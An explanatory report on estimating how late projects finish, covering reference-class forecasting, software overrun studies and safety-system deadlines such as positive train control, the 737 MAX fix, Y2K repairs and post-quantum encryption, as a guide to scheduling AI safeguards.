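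To forecast from past projects, a planner first chooses a reference class of finished projects that resemble hers. A narrow class resembles her project more closely but contains fewer projects. Oxford Global Projects combined bridges with tunnels because their overruns did not differ significantly. De Reyck and colleagues cautioned that small samples can hide real differences, and that two groups with similar medians may have very different extremes. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 people to find out what makes projects similar, identified six key properties, and tested the resulting forecasts on 52 real projects. For a new kind of work, such as an AI safeguard, the choice of class is the most doubtful step.

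**Build the distribution.** She then works out the overrun ratio of each project and sorts the results. Suppose she has ten projects with these invented ratios:

0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.50, 1.90, 3.00

The median is 1.15, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The P80 is 1.50, because eight of the ten projects did not exceed it. The average is higher than the median, at 1.39, mostly because one project took three times as long as planned. If she dropped the highest and lowest values, the average would fall to 1.25. She should keep the list as it is rather than replace it with a bell curve, which would make very late projects look rarer than they are.

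Flyvbjerg and colleagues let the client decide how much risk of lateness is acceptable. The median suits a client who can accept an even chance of running over. Clients with a single very large project usually choose the P80, and the most cautious value the group has used is the P95.

For budgets, there is also a good case for the average. De Reyck and colleagues prefer it to the median because, across a large enough set of projects, money left over from some can pay for the overruns of others. This does not work for deadlines, because finishing one project three months early does not make up for finishing another three months late. When a single date matters, the planner should choose a percentile instead.

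**Apply the uplift.** She multiplies her planned duration by the ratio she has chosen. For a plan of 20 months:

| Accepted chance of lateness | Ratio | Time to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 23 months |
| 20% | 1.50 | 30 months |
| 10% | 1.90 | 38 months |

To have an 80% chance of being on time, she needs to start ten months earlier than her plan implied. She also has to apply the ratio to the same kind of planned date that the past projects used. The uplift will be too small if only the past plans included slack, and she will count slack twice if only her plan includes it.

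Ten projects is a small sample. If the planner had never heard about the project with a ratio of 1.50, the lowest ratio covering at least 80% of the remaining nine would be 1.90, and her allowance would rise from 30 months to 38. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for meaningful results. De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that number, and suggested a more thorough version of the check above, in which the analyst repeatedly drops projects at random and sees how much the answer changes.

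The result also assumes that the new project is typical of its class. The method doesn't use what the team knows about its own task, such as whether the contractor is unusually experienced or a part has never been built before. Planners with detailed information can do better with other methods, which is one reason to test this method against those.

### Has the method made forecasts more accurate?

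Most tests of the method are about cost. The most useful one for schedules, *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016), compares the method with two common alternatives. One is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a planner gives a range for each activity and a computer adds up thousands of random combinations. The other is earned value management, which compares the work completed so far with the plan and projects the final date from the difference.

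One study compared the percentage errors of forecasts for 56 construction projects. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate method for both cost and time. Of the four reference classes tested, which ranged from a whole sector to projects by the same company, the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts. According to the review in the Department for Transport's update, the method beat the others only if the class was large enough and its projects were similar enough to the one being forecast.

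Some of these results are weaker evidence for reference-class forecasting than others. Batselier and Vanhoucke also gave credit for stability, meaning that a forecast changes little during the project, and a forecast made once at the start and never revised is bound to score best on that. The comparison with earned value management matters little to someone choosing a start date, because there is no progress to measure yet. Progress data do help once work has begun. In a later test on 23 projects, the two researchers combined them with reference-class forecasting and predicted cost and time considerably better than other earned-value methods did.

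The update also cites two studies of British offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time. Using data from nine wind farms, Koch and Søndergaard recommended extending the schedule of the planned London Array by 30%. Koch later made the same recommendation using data from ten, and estimated that it would give a 60% chance of meeting the date. But any extension makes a project more likely to finish on time, and neither study tested the method by checking whether about 60% of later wind farms met dates set this way.

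Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a better-designed test on 420 completed building projects in Turkey, although it covered cost rather than delay. They calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and used them to forecast the cost of the rest. This method was the most accurate for estimates made before the design was complete. For later estimates, simple regression and one type of neural network did better. De Reyck and colleagues asked for the British uplifts to be tested in the same way, on projects held back from the calculation.

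Other studies also found that the method works best early. An earlier study of British rail projects for the Department for Transport found that cost forecasts were already quite accurate when planners had properly assessed the risks, and it recommended uplifts only for the early stages. In Saudi Arabia, a model that related overruns to their causes in past projects predicted costs more accurately than reference-class forecasting did. A study of 65 projects at one chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that can be sorted into uniform groups.

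*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* studied 107 major projects and found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after reference-class forecasting was introduced. The projects did not necessarily become cheaper. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million, but only 5% over a budget of £131 million. The improvement was in the forecasts, which is still useful because the government then knows roughly what it is agreeing to pay. Other things may also have changed over the same period.

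The same study compared British projects, which used the method, with American ones, which did not. The UK beat its target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the US missed its own by 17%. This comparison is a more demanding test than the change in the average overrun, although the two countries differ in many other ways. Beating the target may also mean that the uplifts were larger than necessary rather than accurate.

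In *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, Themsen (2019) argued from a case study that reference-class forecasting does not make cost estimates more accurate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui made a similar point about the Edinburgh tram, which cost more than the method had forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the tram's planners had later abandoned the method, and that the original forecast was a P80 estimate, meaning one project in five would be expected to exceed it.

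One failure does not refute a P80 forecast. A case study can show how a forecast went wrong, for instance because the planners chose an unsuitable class or cut the uplift under pressure, but it can't show how often that happens. A single success also says little about the method, since four out of five projects should stay within their P80 even without especially good management. Testing the forecasts requires collecting a large number of them and counting the misses. If 20 independent projects each had a correct P80 date, about four would miss it, and the chance of eight or more misses would be only about 3%. Eight misses would therefore be good evidence that the dates were too early.

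Nobody seems to have published such a count for the British schedule uplifts. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still regard the method's validity and limits as open questions, and Cantarelli co-wrote Flyvbjerg's reply. A planner who has no detailed design but has a decent set of similar projects should probably use the method anyway, since the direct comparisons mostly favour it at that stage. She should treat an 80% date as rough, and compare such dates with when her own projects actually finish.

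## How late is software delivered, and how bad are the worst cases?

Most AI safeguards are partly software. For example, engineers have to write a classifier, connect it to every product and test it. Past software projects should therefore be a better reference class for safeguards than railways or bridges. But estimates of the average schedule overrun range from 10% to 100%, and most studies leave out projects that were never finished.

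### A company whose projects took twice as long

The longest average delay comes from Landmark Graphics, a software company. Todd Little, who worked there, analysed its records in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (2006). *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 106 projects he studied took on average 2.0 times as long as first estimated, and the slowest about 6.7 times as long. The paper calls the slowest case an overrun of close to 700%, but a ratio of 6.7 is an overrun of 570%.

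Little found that the ratios followed a log-normal distribution, a right-skewed distribution in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A project is then as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. If the fit were exact, a mean ratio of 2.0 and a highest ratio of 6.7 would put the median near 1.7 and the P80 near 2.7. Both results are rough because 6.7 is an approximate reading of Little's distribution. The median suggests that a project estimated at 12 months at Landmark had about an even chance of taking more than 20.

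### Do estimates improve as the work goes on?

Many project managers expect their estimates to become more accurate as a project advances. They call this the *cone of uncertainty*, after a chart in which the range of possible outcomes narrows towards the finish. The engineer Barry Boehm published the ranges in a 1981 book. The widest allows for an error of a factor of four in either direction. Boehm described the ranges in a footnote as "determined subjectively", according to *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter on the history of the idea.

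Little tested it with data from Landmark, where managers reported weekly and revised a project's estimate whenever its core team agreed on a new one, about eight times per project. He found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout.

The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), a re-analysis of 882 estimates from 121 Landmark projects, points out that part of the cone of uncertainty is simple arithmetic. The largest possible underestimate shrinks as a project goes on, even if the managers learn nothing. Suppose a project will take 20 months. In month 10, nobody can estimate a total of less than 10 months, so the actual duration can be at most twice the estimate. By month 16, it can be at most 1.25 times the estimate.

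Little's constant range therefore presumably refers to the remaining work. If a team in month 9 says it needs three more months, and the remaining work takes twice that long, it will finish in month 15. It is off by only three months, a smaller error than it could have achieved at the start, but its estimate of the time left was no more reliable than the original estimate.

The software consultancy Construx, in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty does fall if project leaders take specific steps to reduce it, and that companies should not commit to a date before then. Landmark's leaders may not have taken those steps. But this version of the claim is hard to test unless someone lists the steps in advance, because any lasting uncertainty can be blamed on poor leadership. A safeguard team would do better to check whether its own late estimates have been more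 accurate than its early ones.

### Why other studies found shorter delays

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also list earlier studies of software schedules. Several found much shorter average delays than Little did:

| Projects | Year published | Source of the data | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 business applications, five organisations | 1983 | survey of project leaders | 22% |
| 72 development projects, 23 organisations | 1984 | interviews with managers | 22% |
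| 42 projects: those using flexible methods | 2005 | interviews with managers | 10% |
| 42 projects: those finishing each phase before the next | 2005 | interviews with managers | 15% |
| 106 projects at Landmark | 2006 | company records | 100% |
| 89 in-house applications, 89 firms | 2009 | survey of directors | 23% |

Part of the difference may come from what people meant by the planned date. An estimate is a range and a commitment is a single date with a reserve added for risk, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A target is the date somebody wants. A project will look much later when measured against an ambitious target than against a commitment. Landmark's data don't show which kind of date its managers recorded. The Shape of Code notes that the later estimates might reflect what a team had learned, or just a figure that the project's funders would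 accept.

The figures for the shorter delays also all come from managers' own accounts. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Kjetil Moløkken and *Time Predictions* co-author Magne Jørgensen, covers ten surveys, including the one from 1984. Moløkken and Jørgensen warn that managers may under-report overruns. None of the surveys had a procedure for drawing a random sample, and known response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Landmark's company records avoid these problems, but they cover only one company.

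The projects differed too. Little's talk *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty* described Landmark's software as "for market", meaning products for sale. The 1984 projects were fairly small, averaging $103,000 and 10.5 months. A Dutch survey in the review found that 28% of all projects overran by 10% or more, compared with 55% of those that took over 200 person-months of work. The 1984 study found no such effect of size. Moløkken-Østvold (2004), a doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo, concluded that flexible methods may reduce overruns in the amount of work, and that projects for public clients tend to have larger overruns. Flexible methods also make it easier to drop features when time runs short, which may account for some of the punctuality.

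Nobody has separated these explanations. An average delay of around 20% fits most of the studies and is close to the median that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reported for software projects of at least 100 hours. The Landmark result is a reasonable warning for a team whose delivery date began as a target.

The studies' results are closer to each other for the worst cases. The slowest project in the 1984 study overran by 525%, taking 6.25 times as long as planned, which is close to Landmark's ratio of 6.7. Among the 89 in-house applications, the standard deviation of the delay was 59 percentage points, more than twice the average.

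### The largest data set covers costs

Samples of about a hundred projects contain very few disasters. To find more, Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected 5,392 IT projects finished between 2002 and 2014, worth $56.5 billion. About half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached. Some of the 29 supplied projects they had carried out for clients. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that, as with transport projects, relying on willing companies makes overruns look smaller than they are.

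The main result is about cost overruns rather than delays, and it covers 4,677 projects with both estimated and actual costs. The median project was on budget, but the average cost was 1.8 times the budget. One small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

A few extreme projects pulled the average so far above the median. The researchers found that the largest overruns follow a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution in which each doubling of the overrun ratio reduces the number of projects by the same factor. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the share that exceed a ratio of *x* is

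(*x* / 2)^(1 − *α*),

where *α*, the exponent, sets how heavy the tail is. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The best fit was 2.3, so about 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their budget also cost more than four times, and about 5% cost more than 20 times. With a bell curve, the share would fall much faster at each step. Above ten times the budget, the data contain even more extreme projects than the formula predicts.

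Of all 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) are in this tail, meaning they cost more than twice their estimate. The original article gave the share as 26.5%, and *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this percentage refers only to the 1,870 projects that went over budget. The clarification does not change the exponent.

The exponent depends on where the tail begins. It was 3.2 when Flyvbjerg and colleagues counted every project over budget, and 2.3 when they counted only those that cost at least twice their budget. Across all the over-budget projects, the power law fitted clearly better than a log-normal distribution. This is good evidence that a log-normal would understate the risk of very large cost overruns, although it does not prove that the power law is exactly right.

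The conclusion that IT projects have no average cost overrun is too strong. For part of the tail the exponent drops below 2, and a power law that continued forever with such an exponent would have an infinite mean, but real projects end when money or patience runs out. In practice, an average from a small sample depends heavily on whether the sample includes a disaster.

Small and large projects had similar tails, as did different types of IT project. A modest budget therefore does not protect a safeguard from a very large overrun.

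### How one faulty part can delay the rest

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. A fault in one part forces changes in the parts connected to it, which can force changes elsewhere. They compare this with a forest fire, where the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

A simulation tested the idea on a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no links that could pass on a problem. Most of the others were linked to between one and five components, but one was linked to 25 and another to 75. In each run, the computer picked a component at random, added between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost, and added the same amount to every component that the problem reached.

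Suppose the extra cost is 140 units. If the component has no links, the project costs 440 units instead of 300, about 1.5 times its budget. If the component is the one with 75 links, at least 76 components each cost 140 units more, and the project costs at least 36 times its budget. In 5,000 runs, the largest overruns roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5.

This simulation shows that linked components could produce a heavy tail, but not that they produced the one in the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the maximum of 280 units from their worst real project, and assumed that a problem is equally expensive in every component it reaches. The simulated tail began at nearly 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on actual projects. Even so, a safeguard team has good reason to look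 for the component that most others depend on and build it early.

### Are the tails as heavy for time?

The researchers had planned and actual durations for 962 of their projects. These also fitted a power law, with an exponent of 3.3 for projects that ran more than 8% late. According to this fit, about a quarter of those late projects took more than twice as long as planned, and 5% took more than four times as long.

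Extreme delays may not be much rarer than extreme cost overruns, although the tail exponents of 3.3 for time and 2.3 for cost suggest that they are. With those exponents, of the projects that overran by more than a factor of two, about one in 20 would exceed a factor of 20 on cost, but only one in 200 on time. However, the exponents are hard to compare because the schedule tail begins at a ratio of 1.08 and the cost tail at 2.0. When the researchers began the cost tail at 1.0, its exponent was 3.2, almost the same as for schedules. The schedule data also cover only a fifth as many projects, so they may contain too few disasters to show a heavier tail further out.

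There is also reason to expect lighter tails for schedule overruns than for cost overruns. If one late component holds up five teams for a month, the company pays for five idle teams, but the project may slip by only one month because the teams all wait at the same time. Delays add up as costs do only when the work has to happen in sequence.

Little's log-normal and this power law give similar answers for moderately late projects but not for extremely late ones. Of the projects that take more than twice as long as planned, about 16% take more than four times as long under the rough log-normal for Landmark, and 20% do under the power law. The share that takes more than ten times as long as planned is about one in 600 under the log-normal and one in 40 under the power law. A hundred projects are too few to show which fits better, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues published no detailed comparison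 with a log-normal for schedules. Durations are clearly skewed, with a minority of very late projects, but it is uncertain whether their tail is as heavy as the one for costs.

### The argument over the CHAOS report

The widely known CHAOS report by the Standish Group (1995), a research company, gave much gloomier figures. It reported that 31.1% of software projects would be cancelled and another 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates. Only about 16% counted as successes. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, most academic papers that describe a "software crisis" rely on this one study.

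The meaning of the 189% figure is also unclear. A project that costs 189% of its estimate has an overrun of 89%, but Standish has also described the figure as a 189% overrun. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that half of 50 web documents citing the figure gave the overrun as 189% and half gave it as 89%. They recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown and got about 89%.

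Even 89% is far above the average of about 33% in three surveys from 1984 to 1992. Standish left successful projects out of its average, but these were too few to explain the gap. Jørgensen and Moløkken think the choice of projects may explain it, since Standish asked IT executives to share "failure stories". The questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that finished under budget. Standish refused to explain its methods, saying this would be like giving its business away. Jørgensen and Moløkken therefore say they have reasons to doubt the figure but no proof that it is wrong.

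Standish's later surveys gave average overruns of 142%, 69%, 45% and 43%, which would be a remarkably fast improvement for an industry. InfoQ, a software news site, reports that Standish itself was worried by the change between 1994 and 1996, and held back the 1996 survey while it investigated. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, attributed the shift to changes in the software industry, but a sample less focused on failures would also explain it.

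Eveleens and Verhoef, in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), criticise Standish's definition of success. Standish judges a project only by how it compares with its estimates of cost, time and functions, and counts errors in only one direction. A company that doubles all its estimates will therefore look more successful, even though its forecasts are worse. Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened in those projects.

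The CHAOS figures should not be used to correct a safeguard schedule. The better surveys still show that overruns are common. In Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, 60 to 80% of projects ran over on effort, schedule or both.

### Projects that nobody finishes

Standish counted cancelled projects, but the public Landmark data include only completed ones, Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded terminated projects, and Moløkken and Jørgensen's review did not cover abandonment. A cancelled project has no final duration, so it is left out of the average, even though cancellation is the worst result for someone waiting for a safeguard.

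A planner can correct for this if she knows how often similar projects are cancelled. If a share *c* of them are cancelled and she wants a probability *p* of having the safeguard by her date, she can use the percentile *p* / (1 − *c*) among the finished projects. With one project in ten cancelled, an 80% chance means using the 89th percentile of finished projects. If 31.1% were cancelled, as Standish claimed, no date could give her an 80% chance, because fewer than 70% of projects would finish.

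The true rate for safeguards is unknown, and companies sometimes cancel projects because the market changes or they reorganise, not because the work was too difficult. A developer that still needs the safeguard will probably try another design, and the total duration should then include the first attempt. If a team spends 8 months on a classifier, abandons it and builds another in 12, the records may show a 12-month project that finished on time, but the safeguard took 20 months.

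Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that including terminated projects would make their results worse. This is likely for schedules but less certain for costs, since a company may cancel a project before spending its budget.

Cancelled projects still provide some information. If a company cancels a 12-month project in month 18, its overrun ratio would have been more than 1.5 had it been finished. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* and have methods for combining it with complete ones. The standard methods assume that cancelled projects would have run about as late as the others, which is doubtful when companies cancel the ones in most trouble. Developers could make cancelled projects easier to include by keeping a record of the original plan and stopping date for every safeguard they abandon.

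### Plans made with AI coding tools

All these projects finished before AI coding tools were widely used. The tools may shorten the work without making schedules more accurate, because teams that expect to work faster also promise earlier dates.

Suppose a team plans six months of coding and six of integration and testing, and each half takes nine months. The project takes 18 months instead of 12, so the ratio of actual to planned time is 1.5. If AI tools then halve the coding time, the project takes 13.5 months. If the team allows for this correctly, it will plan nine months, and the ratio will still be 1.5. If it assumes that the tools will halve the testing time as well, it will plan six months, and the ratio will rise to 2.25 even though the project finishes sooner than it would have without the tools.

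Testing may be the larger part of the work on safeguards, since a classifier is not finished until it has withstood a serious attempt to break it. A measured gain in coding speed therefore does not justify reducing the allowance for delay. Justifying a reduction would require comparing planned and actual finishing dates for teams that already had the coding tools when they made their plans.

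## Have safety systems in other industries been finished by their deadlines?

Testing and official approval make up much of the work on safety systems in other industries too. American railroads and the aircraft maker Boeing both had deadlines for building safety protections, and both finished long after them. By contrast, most of the computer repairs for the year 2000 were ready in time.

### A braking system that took 12 years

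*Positive train control* (PTC) automatically stops a train that is about to crash or derail. In October 2008, the US Congress told railroads to install it by the end of 2015, which gave them about 7.2 years. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it. The work took 12.2 years, an overrun ratio of 1.7.

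The railroads finished two days before their official deadline, but only because Congress had extended it. In October 2015 Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that met certain conditions. At a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing, Senator John Thune recalled reports that no railroad could meet the original deadline and that many were considering halting service. Enforcing that deadline would have hurt passengers and freight customers, so railroads had good reason to expect an extension.

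The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already warned in *Positive Train Control* (2013) that most railroads would be late. According to SMART Union's *GAO issues PTC report urges flexibility*, three of the four large freight railroads in that review did not expect to finish until 2017 or later.

Two years later, less than four months before the deadline at the end of 2015, GAO's *Positive Train Control* reported when 29 railroads expected to finish, one of which turned out to be exempt. Of the other 28, five expected to have PTC working on their own tracks by the deadline, 20 expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no date.

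Almost all of the 42 railroads then covered needed the extra two years after the extended 2018 deadline, according to an April 2020 GAO release reposted by BLET (2020), a locomotive engineers' union. Nearly every railroad therefore had an overrun ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. This range is narrow compared with other large projects, probably because the law set a final date and the railroads depended on one another. In February 2020 the regulator listed eight railroads as at risk of missing the final date (GAO, 2020), but all eight finished.

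Trains often run on another company's track, and positive train control (PTC) only works if the train and the track can communicate. A railroad could therefore equip all its own lines and still have to wait for the other companies using them to equip their trains. In 2018, GAO listed this dependence among the remaining difficulties, and also doubted whether the regulator had the resources for its share of the work. Almost all the railroads were adding PTC to old equipment, and by 2020 some had problems with software and suppliers.

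Trains without the system kept running in the meantime. In early 2018 the system was working on 45% of track owned by freight railroads and 24% of track owned by passenger railways, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Accident investigators said it could have prevented several recent crashes, including two that happened after the original deadline, one in Washington State in December 2017 that killed three people and one in South Carolina two months later that killed two.

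### The "six weeks" for the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued an emergency order to pilots on November 7 and told Boeing to correct the software (FAA, 2020).

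On November 27, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the 737 MAX software fix would be final in "maybe six weeks-ish", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The news story *Boeing says its software fix for the 737 MAX is ready* adds that he expected the FAA to need another 90 days and told the pilots a typical software revision took six months to a year. He knew how long similar work took, but still expected this fix to be done four to nine times as fast.

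Six weeks plus 90 days would have ended on April 8, 2019, but Boeing was working towards April 12, according to an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). On March 10, 33 days before that target, a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The fix would have come too late even if Boeing had kept to its schedule. A day after the crash, the FAA still expected to make the changes mandatory "no later than April 2019", according to its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019).

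The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and approved its new design on November 17, 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing had planned to take 5.1 months from an earlier emergency order but took 24.3 months, 4.8 times as long as planned.

Boeing's later forecasts were no more accurate. In October 2019 it still expected approval that quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Even if Boeing meant the last day of December, the remaining work took almost six times as long as forecast. Landmark Graphics' estimates of the time remaining also did not improve as projects went on.

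Much of the delay came from work that was not in the original plan. Boeing began with three changes to MCAS. As testing continued, the FAA broadened its review to the surrounding system and identified seven safety issues. Boeing also had to make the plane's two flight-control computers check each other, separate wires that ran too close together, and write or revise eight emergency procedures. The ratio of 4.8 therefore compares a small planned fix with a much larger finished one. This is still the right comparison for anyone waiting for a safe plane, because the FAA did not approve the smaller fix.

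The scope grew this much partly because nobody at the FAA had examined MCAS closely before. The inspector general found that the agency's certification engineers did not review it in detail until after the Lion Air crash. At a technical meeting in 2012, Boeing presented 482 slides, which included two lines of text about MCAS.

The FAA also did its approval work throughout the project instead of at the end. Boeing submitted its final design documents nearly 23 months after the meeting with the pilots, and the FAA approved them a month later, well within the 90 days. But by then the FAA had put more than 60,000 hours into tests, audits and reviews. A planner who had added only 90 days for approval would have missed most of the delay.

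The delay was much less dangerous once the 737 MAX was grounded. Before the grounding, the FAA had relied on its emergency order to pilots. The inspector general concluded that the agency did not address the problem until after the second crash, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

### Why the year 2000 repairs were mostly on time

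Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent much of the late 1990s finding and repairing them.

The US government told its agencies to repair their most important systems by March 31, 1999, nine months before the real deadline of January 1, 2000. The agencies reported that 92% of these systems were ready on that day and nearly all were ready by December. There were few serious failures, though a ground station that processed data from US spy satellites broke down over the New Year.

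In May 1998, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked nuclear plant operators to report by July 1, 1999, whether their plants were ready for the year 2000. Of 103 plants, 68 were. The other 35 still had work to do on systems that did not affect safety, and they finished before the new year. If the work is counted from the commission's request, the slowest plants had an overrun ratio of at most 1.4. Many had started earlier, which would make the ratio lower. These figures are for repairs to plants that were already running, not for nuclear construction, which is known for long delays.

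Everyone faced the same deadline and knew it decades in advance. This contributed more to the success than the fact that nobody could extend the deadline, since a team can still miss a fixed date. Managers could not tell themselves that the problem might arrive later, and they could set an early target and keep the remaining months as a reserve, as the government did.

The Y2K repair work was unusually predictable. Engineers knew the fault and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. They repaired the most important systems first and often cut the scope of the rest. Instead of storing four-digit years, for instance, they could make a program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was quick, but it only postponed the problem, and a few programs failed in January 2020.

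Some critics think much of the work was unnecessary, because countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures. If they are right, some of the systems counted as finished on time never needed repair. The case would then be weaker evidence that organisations can do difficult safety work by a fixed date, though it still shows that they can complete a very large, well-defined programme.

A safeguard team has few of these advantages. It doesn't know when the dangerous capability will arrive, it may not have a full specification, and it can't set a clock forward to see how a future model will behave. But it can also set an early target and protect the most important systems first.

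### Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a closer parallel, because it is uncertain both when the threat will arrive and when the replacement will be finished. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that now protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, and experts disagree about when somebody will. Meanwhile, organisations have to find and replace the old methods everywhere they use them.

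Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, put the problem as an inequality. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years the migration will take, and *Z* the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation is in trouble if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

*X* is included because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 8, and the machine will arrive in 15. The hospital finishes migrating seven years before the machine exists, but the records it sends in year 8 must stay secret until year 18. Everything it sends between year 5 and year 8 will become readable before its 10 years of secrecy are over.

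A late migration makes this much worse. The table shows what happens if the work overruns by as much as PTC did, both for the hospital's records and for a login system, which has no old secrets to protect:

| System | Years of secrecy (*X*) | Years to migrate (*Y*) | Years to the machine (*Z*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, migration on time | 10 | 8 | 15 | 3 years of data exposed |
| Records, overrun ratio 1.7 | 10 | 13.6 | 15 | 8.6 years of data exposed |
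| Login, migration on time | 0 | 8 | 15 | 7 years to spare |
| Login, overrun ratio 1.7 | 0 | 13.6 | 15 | 1.4 years to spare |

The overrun nearly triples the exposure of the records. The login system remains safe unless the machine arrives two years early.

Most AI safeguards are like the login system. A classifier that starts working the day before a dangerous model is released protects against that model's misuse as well as one that started a year earlier. Model weights can be more like the hospital's records, because a thief who copies them before the security is ready keeps the copy.

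Governments have set target dates for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. In a draft from November 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal encryption standards, proposed discouraging the most common key sizes after 2030 and banning the vulnerable methods after 2035. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to identify what they need to replace by 2028, finish the most important replacements by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. The European Union's roadmap of June 2025 calls for high-risk systems to switch by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035.

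It is too early to say whether organisations will meet these dates. Britain's plan allows almost 11 years from its publication. If the migration overran by the same ratio as PTC, it would end in 2043. The work resembles PTC because organisations must change old equipment at many sites and keep it compatible with everyone else's. But the institute published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, so engineers know what to install, while teams that build AI safeguards often don't.

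A government that built the machine might also keep it secret, so the deadline may pass before anyone outside can confirm it, as with AI capability thresholds.

### What makes safety work late

Some of the delay in these cases has ordinary causes, such as optimism and changes in scope. But safety work also has to satisfy people outside the team, withstand deliberate attempts to find faults, and reach everywhere the danger exists.

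**Certification** can create a queue. The Federal Railroad Administration had to certify the system of every railroad that owned track. If a regulator needs a month to review a system and can review four at a time, the last of 41 systems submitted together will wait ten months for its review to begin, even if its builders finished on time. A regulator can also add to the work by asking questions that uncover problems the designers missed, as happened with the 737 MAX. AI developers mostly approve their own safeguards for now, which is quicker but may leave more such problems undiscovered.

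One supplier can delay many projects at once. If several railroads buy software from the same company, a fault in it holds up all of them, and none can solve the problem by working harder. An AI developer that depends on a cloud company for physical security can be delayed in the same way.

Testing can send a design back to an earlier stage. In 2022, a researcher broke Rainbow, a digital signature method, in one weekend using a laptop. Its designers had been working on it for years, and it had reached the final round of the US competition for quantum-resistant standards.

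Plans often include one round of testing, but the number of rounds is uncertain. If the design has a probability *q* of failing each round and being sent back, the expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − *q*). Suppose *q* is one half and each round of redesign and testing takes four months. A plan with one round allows four months, but the average project needs two rounds, or eight months, and one in eight needs at least four rounds, or 16 months. This assumes that *q* stays the same, though it may fall as the team fixes faults or rise as the testers get better at attacking the design.

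Installation at many sites is slow because it isn't finished until the last site is done. If each of 41 railroads has a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them finish on time is only 12%. Even at 99% each, it is 66%. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to a safeguard that has to run on several products and cloud platforms, though a partial installation still protects the places where it is running.

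The 737 MAX is a more recent example. After smoke entered aircraft in two incidents in 2023, Boeing and the engine maker CFM had to correct the software. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the inspector general's warning that pilots remain vulnerable to the same problem. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) says US airlines were flying about 612 737 MAXs and about 197 Airbus jets with related engines in May 2025. Airlines will still have to install the fix on each plane after regulators approve it.

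### How much can a few cases tell a planner?

| Programme | Time planned | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | 7.2 years | 12.2 years | 1.7 |
| 737 MAX flight-control fix | 5.1 months | 24.3 months | 4.8 |
| Year 2000 work at 103 nuclear plants | 13.7 months | up to 19.7 months | at most 1.4 |
| Quantum-resistant migration in Britain | 10.8 years | unfinished | unknown |

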